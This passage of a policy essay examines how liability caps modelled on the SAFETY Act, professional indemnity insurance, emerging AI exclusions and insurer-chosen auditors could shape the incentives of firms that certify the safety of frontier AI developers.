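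Other legislators are still interested in protecting developers. AI Frontiers describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it. Fathom still proposes a rebuttable presumption for developers that pass verification, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 has succeeded the Great American AI Act draft and keeps that draft's licensed verifiers.

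### The SAFETY Act as a model

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies hesitated to sell security equipment because a single failure during a terrorist attack might bankrupt them. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which lets sellers apply to the Department of Homeland Security. The department examines whether the product or service works and sets how much liability insurance the seller must carry. It cannot require more insurance than the seller can buy on the market without making the product unreasonably expensive.

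If an act of terrorism then causes losses, the seller's liability is capped at the insured amount, and victims cannot claim punitive damages. They can sue only the seller, not its suppliers or customers. A higher tier of approval creates a presumption that the seller is not liable at all. The presumption fails if the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in its application.

Courts have rarely tested the Act's protection. After a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM argued that the Act barred the victims' claims because a security firm with federal approval had worked at the event. MGM settled for up to $800 million before any court ruled on the argument.

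Linking the liability cap to the insurance is attractive for AI auditors. Suppose a regulator required the provider in the worked example to buy $100 million of cover and capped its liability at the same amount. Its insurer would pay the whole of a successful claim, so the partners would no longer risk losing their firm and $400 million of future income, which was why they had refused to sign.

If losses reached $10 billion, however, 99% would lie above the cap. Congress sent all claims to the seller because terrorists rarely pay damages. An AI law would have to leave the developer fully liable, because sending all claims to the auditor would excuse the company that built the model. Even then, victims might need another source of money if the developer went bankrupt. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses no-fault compensation for harm from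 AI agents, which would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Developers could finance a similar fund for losses above an auditor's cap.

The provider's care would then depend mainly on the insurer and the regulator. Homeland Security can test a scanner by planting a dummy bomb. A regulator could similarly test AI auditors by giving them a file with one evaluation secretly left out, but nobody has yet shown how well such a test predicts performance at a real developer. California's Government Operations Agency will have to examine the methods of organisations that apply for designation. That review could eventually form the basis for a liability cap, though SB 813 does not offer one.

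### What professional indemnity insurance pays for

A provider may not need a legal limit on its liability if an insurer will cover that liability. Professional indemnity insurance usually works on a claims-made basis, which means the policy in force when someone makes the claim pays, not the one in force when the provider did the work. If a provider signs an opinion in July 2028 and a patient's family sues in 2031, the claim falls under the 2031 policy, which will pay only if it covers work done in 2028.

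This creates a particular risk for a new subject. If the insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2030, the provider loses cover for an opinion it signed in 2028. The provider can reduce this risk by reporting a known problem to its insurer before the policy expires, or by buying an extended period for reporting claims. Neither helps much if nobody has noticed the problem yet. A small tester that closes will also need extra cover for claims that arrive later.

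Every insurance policy has a limit, and under many policies the auditor's legal fees count towards it. An auditor with $20 million of such cover that spends $5 million on its defence has $15 million left to compensate victims. The auditor usually pays the first part of each claim itself, which gives it some reason to be careful.

The standard exclusions in professional liability policies fit AI safety work badly. These policies generally don't pay for deliberate fraud, and they often exclude promises that go beyond ordinary professional care. An assessor that guaranteed a model's safety might therefore lose its cover, while one that gave an opinion on a defined procedure would keep it. Many also exclude bodily injury, because insurers expect a general liability policy to cover it, but many general liability policies exclude professional services. An assessor facing a claim over a patient's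 death could find that neither policy pays.

Large accounting firms have long had trouble buying enough liability insurance. In a 2006 study for the European Commission, the consultancy London Economics found that commercial insurance for very large claims had shrunk sharply. What remained would have covered less than 5% of some of the biggest claims that firms had recently faced. The largest networks relied instead on captives, which are insurers that the firms own.

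A captive insurer spreads the losses from a bad year across several countries and years, and may buy some protection from outside reinsurers. But the partners still bear most of the losses, which gives them a strong incentive to work carefully and a reason to avoid clients whose claims could exhaust the captive's funds. The study is 20 years old. American auditors have since paid much less in shareholder lawsuits, so insurers may now offer more cover, although none of this experience involves AI safety opinions.

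Even when a provider is insured, victims go unpaid for losses above the policy limit or where an exclusion applies. Shavell found that the effect of insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can recognise good work and charge less for it. The price also depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. If the insurer agrees with the provider in the worked example that the chance of a claim is 0.5%, $100 million of cover costs at least $500,000. If it puts the chance at 3%, the cover costs at least $3 million, more than the provider's whole margin. A careful provider could then refuse to sign because its insurer knows too little about it.

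### AI exclusions and AI policies in 2026

Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard forms for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions of generative AI for general liability policies in January 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their AI liabilities. Berkley's broadest exclusion is the most worrying for auditors because it is available for professional liability policies and applies to claims arising from anyone's use or development of AI. That would seem to include a lawsuit over an auditor's opinion on somebody else's model.

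Many insurance policies still don't mention AI and may cover it by default. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from this "silent" cover. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think that fears about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated. They expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did when it went from a tiny market to $16.6 billion a year in the United States.

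CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is more pessimistic. It cites an assessment in which generative AI failed three of the industry's nine usual tests of insurability and strained five others. The most basic problem was that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. An assurance opinion could supply some of that information. But insurers might want AI systems audited before they cover them, and auditors want insurance of their own before they sign an opinion.

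Some companies already sell insurance specifically for AI risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched with $15 million from investors to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). An AIUC employee writing for the Institute for Law and AI also named Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch as start-ups in the market. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that in March 2026 HSB, a division of the reinsurer Munich Re, began offering small businesses cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from their use of AI. One of HSB's examples is a chatbot that gives a customer installation instructions that lead to water damage.

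These products mainly protect businesses that build or use AI. No insurer appears to have publicly offered a policy for an assessor whose opinion on a frontier developer proves wrong. An accounting firm's existing policy might cover the work without naming it, if the policy defines professional services broadly enough and has no AI exclusion. A specialist tester is less likely to have such a policy. Either would be wise to get the insurer's written agreement to cover the work before signing. If an assessor had adequate cover agreed in writing and still declined to give a high-assurance opinion, liability would be a less convincing explanation.

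Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for AI exclusions. A clear exclusion would at least let an audit provider buy a separate policy or raise its fee. If its policy doesn't mention AI, the provider may learn only after an accident whether it is covered.

### Letting the developer's insurer choose the auditor

Insurers could also replace developers as the auditor's client. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers) proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers stake their own capital on the risk assessment. Insurers could employ their own experts or hire outside ones.

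This would remove the developer's power to reward an obliging assessor with another contract, which is Scholl's main concern. It could also reduce the assessor's fear of lawsuits, because the report would be private to the insurer, which understands risk and could agree to limit the assessor's liability. Third parties would find it harder to claim they had relied on a report they never saw. But customers and investors would lose the published opinion they might have wanted, and would have to infer the developer's safety from the fact that it had insurance.

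The insurer has a financial reason to care about accuracy only for losses up to the policy limit. If it covers $1 billion and an accident causes $10 billion of losses, victims would depend on the developer for the other $9 billion. Insurers would probably pay more attention to frequent small accidents than to rare catastrophes, which are the main subject of a safety framework.

Compulsory cover might not be available either. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some AI companies, unable to buy enough insurance, have considered setting aside investors' money for claims. Anthropic has reportedly used some of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement. If a law required more insurance than anyone would sell, developers would have to stop work or regulators would have to grant exemptions, much as the SEC did when the rating agencies withheld consent.

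Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, told a California working group that insurance alone would probably not make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. If a law shields a developer from claims, the insurer has little to pay for and little reason to inspect the developer. Likewise, auditors with a complete safe harbour would have no use for expensive cover. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, observe that SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, focuses on reporting instead of liability.

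The strongest doubts come from experience with cyber insurance. In 2012 American officials hoped that insurers would identify the best security measures and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, say that insurers largely failed to do so. Insurers lacked good data because companies left many incidents unreported and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

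Most cyber insurers relied on questionnaires and set prices by a company's revenue and industry. A customer could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Better security rarely earned a lower premium. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, because AI safety is even harder to assess and insurers that skip thorough inspections can charge less. They prefer regulations that require companies to report harm and undergo audits.

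Tech Policy Press is more hopeful, crediting insurers' anxiety about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication common. Both accounts could be accurate, since an insurer can insist on one simple measure without being able to judge a whole security system. An insurer might require a frontier developer to record an approval before every release but struggle to judge whether the tests behind the approval were any good.

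Unlike the cyber insurance market, the market for insuring frontier AI developers has only a few large customers. A policy for one of them could cover an enormous sum, so a detailed inspection would cost little compared with the premium. That weakens the argument that insurers will find inspections too expensive. But with so few customers, an insurer cannot learn much from past claims or easily spread its risk. A fault in one widely used model could also lead to claims from thousands of businesses at once.

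Insurers have a further reason not to inspect their customers closely. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* warns that an insurer could face a claim itself if it finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), for example, the Illinois Supreme Court upheld damages against an insurer that had carelessly inspected a construction hoist, which later fell and killed or injured workers. Legislatures in several states, including Illinois, then protected insurers from some such claims. An insurer that inspected an AI model might ask for the same protection that AI auditors want now.
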